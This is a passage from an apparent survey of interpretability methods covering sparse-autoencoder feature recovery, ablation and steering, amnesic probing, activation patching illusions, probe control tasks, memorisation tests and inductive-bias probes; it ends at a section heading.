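In all these experiments the researchers knew the rules behind the data but had to guess how the network would represent them. Korznikov and colleagues, whose frozen autoencoders the previous section described, removed that uncertainty by using artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as planted features, and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them, chosen at random, with varying strengths. They then trained four autoencoder designs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, so the settings matched the way the data was made. They counted a planted feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

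In the more realistic version, some features are common and most are rare, with frequencies from about one vector in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

The feature frequencies help explain how an autoencoder can reconstruct the data well but recover the features so poorly. Korznikov and colleagues spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·². The most common share s of the features then accounts for about 1 − 10^(−4.3s) of all the times that any feature is active, which is 55 per cent for s = 0.08. An autoencoder could therefore account for more than half of the activity with only these features. It can explain part of the rest with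 latents that point in roughly useful directions without matching any one feature.

How many features are recovered depends on the choice of design as well as on how rare the features are. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3) but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

The exact percentages probably do not carry over to language models. Twenty active features in 100 dimensions have less room each than the features in Gemma 2 2B, where the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues fitted used 80 to 320 latents at a time in 2,304 dimensions. Features in a real network are also not random directions that occur independently, which could make them easier to find or, as with feature absorption, harder.

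### What a missing feature shows

Suppose that a researcher thinks a network is as likely as not to have learned some property, searches an autoencoder's latents for it, and finds nothing. If the search finds a share r of the properties that a network has learned and never reports one that it has not, the probability that the network learned this one is now

(1 − r) / (2 − r)

| Share of learned properties that the search finds | Probability of learning after a failed search |
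|---|---|
| 8 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 43 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

At the recovery rate of the three weaker designs, a failed search is very weak evidence that a property is absent. Only a search that rarely misses anything can give good evidence of absence, and nobody knows how much a search misses outside artificial settings. The recovery rate for a rare property is probably below the average.

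Failure to find a feature means more when the search covers the forms that its representation could take. In the Othello network, linear probes for black and white identified a disc's colour little better than chance, while a nonlinear probe could read it almost perfectly. In the three-bit process, the missing geometry was spread over several layers. A researcher who suspects that a network has not learned a property should therefore train a nonlinear probe with labels on all the layers together before relying on the absence of a matching latent. The same probe should also be tested on a comparable property that the network certainly has learned. If it succeeds there but reads the suspected property no better than it would from a random network, the failure begins to count as evidence that training added nothing. Even then, the network might apply a rule through many local patterns, as the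 Othello network seems to, without representing the rule anywhere.

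## Changing a feature to see whether the network uses it

A simple classifier can tell from BERT's final activations whether a word begins a phrase, with 85 per cent accuracy. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed the information that such classifiers rely on and found that BERT predicted words as well as before. BERT's activations contained the property, but the experiment gave no sign that BERT used it to predict words. A classifier's accuracy can't show whether a network uses a property, so researchers have to change the activations and measure what happens to the output.

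Such tests also help show whether a latent reflects the network or only the text, because Bricken and colleagues fitted their autoencoder without information about how the model turns activations into predictions.

### Three tests of the Arabic feature

The cheapest test requires no text. Bricken and colleagues multiplied the direction d of the Arabic-script feature by the weights between it and the output:

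w = d W_down π L W_unembed

W_down turns the neurons' activity into the layer's output, π and L approximate the normalisation that follows, and W_unembed gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Most entries of w are near zero. A small group of entries is much higher, and these belong mainly to tokens that are Arabic characters or the first halves of Arabic characters that the tokenizer splits in two.

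When the feature is active at strength f, a token's logit rises by about f times the token's entry in w. With a strength of 6 and an entry of 0.5 (invented numbers), the logit rises by 3, which multiplies the token's odds by e³, or about 20. Bricken and colleagues list three ways such weights could exaggerate the feature's role. Its real activations could be too weak to matter, other features could make the same tokens so improbable that a twentyfold increase changes little, or the approximation of the normalisation could be poor.

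Ablation avoids all three problems because it uses the real model on real text. The researchers ran the model up to the layer with the feature, subtracted the feature's contribution on every token of a passage, and ran the rest of the model. They then compared the probability of each actual next token with and without the feature. If that probability fell from 0.20 to 0.05, for example, the loss on the token would rise by ln 4, or about 1.4. Removing the feature worsened predictions of Arabic-script tokens, especially where the feature had been more active. Predictions improved only for punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts, such as the full stop.

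Steering instead sets the feature to a chosen value. Bricken and colleagues gave the model the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", fixed the Arabic feature at the highest value they had observed, and sampled a continuation. The model produced text that matched the feature's label instead of continuing the numbers.

| If this were true | Direct effect on tokens | Removing the feature | Fixing it high |
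|---|---|---|---|
| The latent reflects only a pattern in the text | No preference for Arabic | Arabic predictions hardly change | No shift towards Arabic |
| The model uses the feature to predict Arabic | Raises Arabic tokens | Arabic predictions get worse, and few others do | Arabic text |
| The feature could promote Arabic, but others already do enough | Raises Arabic tokens | Arabic predictions hardly change | Arabic text |
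| Any change to this layer does damage | No preference for Arabic | All predictions get worse | Garbled text |

The results match the second row. Only ablation distinguishes that row from the third, so even a striking steering result is not enough to show that a network normally relies on a feature.

The direct effect on tokens can also understate a feature's role. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some point in directions that have almost no direct effect on token scores, and the tokens they promote make no apparent sense. Yet removing some of these latents changed how evenly the model spread probability over possible next tokens far more than removing randomly chosen latents did.

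This happens mostly because the normalisation divides the activation vector by its overall size before the model computes the scores. Suppose only the first number in a two-number vector affects the scores. After dividing by the vector's length, the first number is 1 for (3, 0) but 0.6 for (3, 4). The second number has no direct effect on any token, but it makes the model less confident by shrinking every score. When Sun and colleagues held the scaling fixed, the ablation had a much smaller effect. Other latents of this type had a negligible effect on confidence, and it is unclear what they do, if anything.

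### Removing a property instead of a latent

Elazar and colleagues' method does not require an autoencoder. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations, then removed the direction that the classifier used. For a direction w of length 1, this turns the activation h into

h̃ = h − (w · h) w

A new classifier can often still find the property in what remains, so they repeated the removal until classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common label. They called this amnesic probing. Because removing any direction may harm the model, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the property and retrained its last step, to see whether losing that property alone could account for the damage.

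The table shows results at BERT's final layer, in per cent. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly. The task was easy because the input contained the word BERT had to predict.

| Property | Classifier's accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
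| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a classifier's accuracy on a property and how much removing that property hurt the network's performance, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. The comparison of phrase starts with the 12 parts of speech is more persuasive, because classifiers could identify both well but only removing the parts of speech did any damage.

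BERT still seems to use phrase boundaries a little when it has to infer a word from context, mostly before the final layer. With the word hidden from the input, removing information about phrase ends reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions reduced it by 0.4. Removing the information from a middle layer had a larger effect than removing it from the last one.

The grammatical relations show the opposite problem. To remove them, the researchers had to delete 738 of the 768 directions in the space, and deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated this experiment and found that random removal did more damage, leaving accuracy at 4.7 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent after the targeted removal. They then tried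 two methods that remove only about one direction for each label. Mean projection uses the difference between the average activation for a label and the average for all others, and LEACE provably leaves no linear classifier able to detect the property.

With LEACE, removing grammatical relations lowered word prediction from 94.1 to 86.8 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 93.7. BERT therefore probably uses grammatical relations, but most of the original 87-point drop came from damage to other information. Mean projection gave a larger drop, to 79.5 per cent, so the size of the effect still depends on the method. Both methods target information that linear classifiers can detect, and a network could still use information that remains in another form.

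### Patching and unnatural activations

Removing a property tests whether the network needs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, contrasts this with activation patching, which tests whether the patched information is enough to produce the behaviour. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves some of its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the saved activations were enough to change the answer. To patch only a direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces the component along v in the second run with the component from the first.

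Even a patch made entirely of natural values can produce an activation that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The paper also reports that activations in real models diverged from natural ones after patching, and even after being replaced with an autoencoder's reconstruction. Steering can push activations much further from natural ones, since some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

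Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network does not use on natural inputs. A pernicious departure can make an experiment produce exactly the predicted answer even if the network does not normally compute the answer that way.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. The input therefore reaches the output only through the third unit.

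Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the value for an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The first unit, which is disconnected, differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which is dormant. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction therefore appears to represent the input, even though the third unit still has its old value of 1 and the extra 4 came through the dormant unit.

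Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to someone, the model should name Mary. They searched for the direction that best made the model treat the names as if their order were reversed when it was patched. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A figure above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

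| Patched location | Everything there | Best single direction | The same direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Changing one direction in the neurons seemed to have a far larger effect than changing the whole layer, but most of that effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common in neuron layers. In this model, 3,072 neurons write to an output with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the neuron space's dimensions have no effect on later computation.

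In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as ordinary facts about how networks spread representations over many neurons. They also object that the neuron patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they count as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues argued that a circuit often combines several components, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own. This argument is reasonable, but it does not explain why patching the whole layer had no such effect. The −8 per cent result is the best evidence that the direction did not show how the layer normally works.

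Wu and colleagues' most technical objection is that the test for disconnected parts also rejects the correct direction in the small network. Removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction changes the patch's result from 5 to 1.8. But this leaves the remaining direction with a length of about 0.45, while Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the direction to that length brings the result back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The small network therefore cannot show whether the test works, and the relevant evidence is the comparison in GPT-2.

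### How common hidden pathways are

In a real model, nobody knows which successful patches used the normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers could switch the pathways off to tell whether a patch had depended on them.

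On a task about choosing "he" or "she", searches that optimised a direction for its effect on the output usually found the hidden pathways. When the pathways involved unusual activity in individual neurons, between 81 and 100 per cent of the searches' successful patches worked mainly through those pathways. On this task, two common measures of how far a patched activation was from natural ones were worse than guessing at identifying the successes that depended on a hidden pathway.

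In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for verb agreement, in a search that excluded the directions most likely to contain the real signal. These figures may be too low because the check can miss cases where each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unnatural.

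The Arabic feature is less open to this objection. Nobody chose its direction for its effect on the output, so the autoencoder could not have exploited a hidden pathway as an optimised search can. The model also has only one layer, so an unusual activation has no later neurons to trigger. Setting the feature to a high value after a list of numbers still creates a state that would rarely occur naturally, but ablating the feature on real Arabic text gives a consistent result.

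### Backups that hide a use

Redundancy can make an ablation miss a feature that the network uses. Suppose a correct token leads its only rival by 10 logits, of which two features supply 5 each. These invented numbers give:

| Features removed | Lead in logits | Probability of the correct token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| Either one | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

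If two features can substitute for each other, removing one at a time would make each seem unimportant, even though together they account for the whole prediction. Other features also respond to Arabic script, so ablating the Arabic feature alone probably understates how much the model relies on features for Arabic as a group.

In deeper networks, later parts can also compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the "hydra effect", described by McGrath and colleagues in 2023, in which other pathways make up for an ablated component. Elazar and colleagues saw a related recovery in BERT. When they removed information about the 12 parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, classifiers could still read the parts of speech from later layers, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The removal had left enough other information for the network to make them readable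 again.

Researchers can look for backup features by removing groups of related features together and by checking whether the property reappears later in the network. Neither method guarantees that they will find every backup, so an ablation with no effect is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use a feature than an ablation with an effect is that it does.

### Why observation cannot replace the experiment

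These difficulties might tempt a researcher to estimate a feature's effect from ordinary activations and outputs instead. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that this can fail completely. They study the first-order effect of an edit, meaning the effect one would calculate from the network's slope at its natural activations:

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

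H is the activation, F(H) is the output the researcher cares about, Δ(H) is the edit, and ∇F is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes in each direction. E is the average over prompts.

Take two features, a and b, that always have the same value on natural text, and suppose that the output always equals that value. One formula that fits is

F(a, b) = a + t(b − a)

Because a and b are equal on every prompt, the last term is always zero, whatever t is, so a researcher can't determine t from any amount of this text. But if the researcher raises a by 1 and leaves b alone, the output changes by 1 − t.

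| t | Formula for the output | Effect of raising a by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 1 |
| 1 | b | 0 |
| 6 | 6b − 5a | −5 |

All three networks produce identical observations, and in each, a correlates perfectly with the output. Yet changing a may help, do nothing or do harm. Guo and colleagues use the case where it does nothing as their example.

The general result has two main conditions. First, the average edit must point at least partly outside the directions in which the observed activations differ. In the example, natural activations vary only along the line a = b, and the edit leaves that line. Second, the researcher must be unable to rule out functions that differ by an added linear term, such as t(b − a). Assuming that the network responds smoothly does not rule them out, because a linear term adds no curvature. Under these conditions, the observations are compatible with every value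 of α, positive or negative.

More varied text can break the first condition. In the example, a single prompt with a = 1 and b = 0 would reveal t. Guo and colleagues calculated effects for groups of at most 11 prompts. The activations from 11 prompts can differ in at most ten directions, but the activations had thousands of dimensions, so nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. The theorem does not imply that this would still be true with an unlimited supply of text.

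The second condition describes a researcher who has only recorded activations and outputs. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate the gradient or make the edit. Guo and colleagues did both, using GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For latents selected by a standard statistical method, the first-order effect was typically 3 to 5 per cent as large as a linear probe implied. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent.

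The probe's figures are so low partly because it read only the last token. Many of the latents never fired there, so it predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Gradients predicted the effects of small edits very well. But when the researchers steered latents to five times their highest observed activation, most of the gradient predictions were off by more than half, so the effects of large edits have to be measured directly.

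### From use to learning

A feature's effect on the output is better evidence that the network learned the feature in training when the effect matches what activates the feature. The Arabic feature responds to Arabic and makes Arabic output more likely, and random weights would be very unlikely to produce that match. An effect alone is not enough, because changing the activations of an untrained network also changes its output, usually in ways unrelated to what activated the feature. Even when the effect matches, the direction may not be one of the network's own units, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen autoencoders did about as well as ordinary ones at editing facts.

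If changing a feature has no effect, the network may still have learned it. The network may have a backup, or the feature may affect an output that nobody measured. For example, a plural feature might affect pronouns when the test only measures verbs. The feature may also matter only later in the text. In the three-bit process that Shai and colleagues studied, the network kept distinctions that mattered for predicting later bits but not the next one. An ablation that measured only the next prediction would not detect that the network uses these distinctions.

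Training can also produce a representation that has no use of its own. If plural nouns and the word "many" often occur together, a direction that the network learned for plural nouns may also carry some information about "many". Removing only the information about "many" might then leave the network's output unchanged, even though that information came from training.

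## How trained probes and behavioural tests compare

Sparse autoencoders are one way to study what a network has learned. Researchers can also train a probe to read a chosen property from the activations, or test only the network's outputs. Both methods are older than sparse autoencoders, and both give better evidence than a feature does on some questions.

A probe is trained to predict a property that somebody has labelled, such as a word's part of speech, while an autoencoder trains without labels. A probe therefore can't reveal a property that nobody thought to label, but it can find one that no single autoencoder latent matches well, as happened with the Othello board. Unlike an autoencoder, a probe may also learn the task from its labels instead of finding the answer in the network.

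### Probes that do the learning themselves

Hewitt and Liang studied this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector based on the sentence it appears in. Even if ELMo's vectors only identified the word, a probe could memorise that "the" is a determiner and "pizza" is a noun, and then tag most new sentences correctly.

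To measure how much a probe can memorise, they invented control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "the" might count as a plural noun every time. No grammatical pattern links words with the same random tag, which means that a probe has to memorise them one by one. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

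| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the largest can also memorise random tags with nearly the same accuracy. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on random rules (93.0 per cent) than on real grammar (92.3 per cent). Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help, but smaller hidden layers and a penalty on large weights did.

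Selectivity can also change the result of a comparison with an untrained network. When Hewitt and Liang put untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, against 96.6 for ELMo's second trained layer. Accuracy therefore showed almost no gain from training, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained one. They infer that word identity is harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe must get its accuracy from something that training produced. This is plausible but indirect, since a low score on random tags doesn't show what the probe relied on for the real ones.

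Control tasks can also mislead, because a high score may come from informative activations as well as from a powerful probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) probed a model through prompts and got 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's representations can't help with random labels. A vector that clearly identifies the word already supplies half of what the control task requires.

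Researchers can adapt the idea to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched in. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control. On average, their area under the ROC curve exceeded the control's by about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B and about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B.

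### Choosing the best of many latents

An autoencoder is trained without labels, so it can't memorise them. But a researcher usually needs labels to choose the latent for a given property, and this choice is also a way of fitting to the labels.

Searching 131,000 latents for the one that best matches a set of labels leaves fairly little room for memorising them. If each latent is treated as either on or off, the search is guaranteed to match at most 17 arbitrary yes-or-no labels, because 17 labels can take about 131,000 different patterns (2¹⁷). A linear probe on 1,000-dimensional activations can usually match about 1,000 arbitrary labels. So if a single latent agrees with thousands of labels, memorisation doesn't explain the match.

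With few examples, chance still matters. If m latents have nothing to do with the property, the highest correlation among them over n examples will be roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

For 131,000 independent latents, this is about 0.49 with 100 examples and 0.05 with 10,000. A researcher can remove the effect by testing the chosen latent on fresh examples.

Fresh examples don't help when the dataset contains a misleading pattern. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) searched for latents that matched 113 yes-or-no tasks. For one task, a latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, but it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. Another latent separated headlines from Barack Obama's presidency from other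 headlines with a score of 0.78, although it responds to strings of numbers. Such coincidences become more likely as dictionaries grow. They may also help explain why the autoencoders with random directions that Korznikov and colleagues tested did nearly as well as ordinary ones at probing.

Ordinary probes fail in the same way. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression probe for ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of The Pile, it too was most active on punctuation. So a search that uses no labels during training avoids most of the memorisation problem, but it can still pick out something that only accompanies the property in the labelled data.

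A latent that matches its label almost perfectly may still detect a narrower property than the label suggests. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The network may well represent living rooms in both languages, but this latent is evidence only that it represents the English phrase.

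### Latents against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether latents make better probes. They expected an advantage when labels are few or unreliable, since a good latent would already isolate the concept and leave little to learn. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers that used the full activations of Gemma 2 9B.

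For most conditions, they used validation data to choose the best method for each task, then measured that method on test data. They did this once with latents among the options and once without. Someone who instead tries many autoencoders and reports the best test score will sometimes see an advantage that isn't there.

| Condition | What varied | Effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly worse on average |
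| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks with translated or altered test texts | Often worse |

An earlier report from Anthropic found a slight advantage for latents on one dataset. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the value at the last token. When they used the highest value too, the share of tasks on which latents did better rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes also used every token, through a learned weighting.

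These results are better evidence of how complete the latents are than of whether a network learned the properties they match. A probe can combine every dimension of the activations, while a handful of latents leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to capture or divided among its other latents. An ordinary probe is therefore more sensitive for testing whether a network carries a property chosen in advance. For example, in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), linear probes recovered information about morphology, but no single latent passed the tests for it.

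Newer dictionaries have not obviously changed this. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents ConSDL, a method that finds more consistent units across training runs that start from different random weights. Using its best one or five units, ConSDL performed close to the strongest autoencoders on the same 113 language tasks and on six image datasets, and beat them in several settings. It improves the consistency of the units more than how well they match labelled properties.

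Latents do have an advantage when the labels are wrong. Using CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seems to fire on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where it differed from the labels were in fact ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the single latent matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents, which in turn did considerably better than ordinary logistic regression. This is probably because a probe fits some of the labellers' mistakes, and choosing only one latent leaves little room for that.

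### When outputs are enough

Behavioural tests ignore a model's activations, but for some properties they leave no reasonable doubt that the model learned them in training. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. That output is enough to conclude that the model learned the text in training, without finding a feature.

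To measure memorisation throughout a book, they took a passage of 100 tokens about every ten characters, gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the other 50 exactly. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if a model gives every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, p is only about 0.5 per cent. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised when p is at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. A model that had not been trained on the passage might give each correct token a probability of 10 per cent (an invented but generous figure), and p would then be 10⁻⁵⁰. A p of 0.1 per cent is therefore very strong evidence that the model was trained on the passage. This evidence applies only to a particular model and book. Most of the 14 models they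 tested had not memorised most of the 200 books.

The argument depends on the passage being hard to produce in any other way. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) therefore requires a match to be nearly verbatim and long enough that memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, show that exact matches on shorter passages can mislead. They trained language models, found 50-token sequences that the models completed exactly from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of these sequences. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments remained in the data, and some sequences followed simple patterns such as counting. When they also deleted partial matches,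 the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this experiment with the open model OLMo-2-1B and found that many of the completed sequences were software licences and other boilerplate. A model that completes a common copyright notice has learned the wording, but it could have learned it from any of thousands of similar notices.

A failed completion is much weaker evidence that a model has not memorised a passage than a successful one is that it has. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that, for one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a model had no chance of producing the exact text but an 86 per cent chance of producing a version within five small edits. A test that accepted only exact copies would have missed this near-verbatim memorisation.

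### Different rules behind the same outputs

For most properties, good performance has more than one possible explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this underspecification and notes that a similar problem in cognitive science encouraged the development of brain imaging.

For example, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. Someone can predict a planet's next position by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing the curve, or by calculating the force and how it changes the planet's motion. Both methods give the same answer if nothing disturbs the orbit.

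In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict such orbits and varied how many past positions each could use. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for quantities that describe the ellipse. The table gives approximate R² values, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Positions visible to the network | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
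| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions seems to fit ellipses, and the one with two seems to calculate forces. The first also predicts distant positions more accurately, so a researcher who looked only at predictions might conclude that it had learned the physics better. The probes provide evidence that the outputs can't, though not proof. Because the sun's mass is fixed in this dataset, the force depends only on the planet's current position, so a probe could estimate forces fairly well even from a network that never computes them. That may be why the lower scores are as high as 0.9. The study also used only probes and didn't test whether changing the force or ellipse directions would change the predictions.

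A network may also have learned something that the test inputs never bring out. If a rule matters on one input in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 inputs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no relevant case.

### Whether a learned law carries over to new tasks

One way to tell such rules apart is to give the network a new task in which they lead to different answers. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, do this with a method called an inductive bias probe, which examines the network's outputs, whereas a trained probe reads its activations. They train the network further on many small datasets, each built from a different function of the true state (for planets, their masses, relative positions and relative velocities), and examine how it extrapolates. A network that has learned to process its inputs in terms of this state should treat two inputs alike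 when their states are alike.

Vafa and colleagues trained their orbit model, a transformer with 109 million parameters, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position. They then made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, trained a separate copy of the model on each, and compared the results with an "oracle" that received the true state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

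In a second experiment, they trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. From five samples of solar systems, the program recovered five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The oracle's answers gave the correct law every time.

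The comparison favours the oracle in one respect, because it received each planet's mass directly. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a network hardly needs to work out that mass to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, which is enough to infer the effect of the masses. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again the recovered formula was wrong. Missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to fully explain the error.

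*From Kepler to Newton* suggests another explanation. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear readout of position from the token vectors reached an R² of only 0.86, which is too crude for calculating distances accurately. But exact coordinates alone did not produce Newton's law, since the network given 100 positions still favoured ellipses. Training rewards any method that predicts the next position, and continuing the curve works very well for a network with a long record of the orbit.

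Something similar may explain the results for Othello. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the networks on 100 examples at a time. They measured how consistently a network gave the same answer for different move sequences leading to the same board, and how well it distinguished different boards. On both measures, a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's, and 1 is perfect.

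| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards distinguished |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Training the network to predict moves did not improve its results on either measure, even though its top choice was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. It was worse at distinguishing boards that allowed the same next moves (0.458) than boards that allowed different ones (0.625). Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks tend to group boards by their legal moves, the only information about a board that their training required.

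### When features and behaviour disagree

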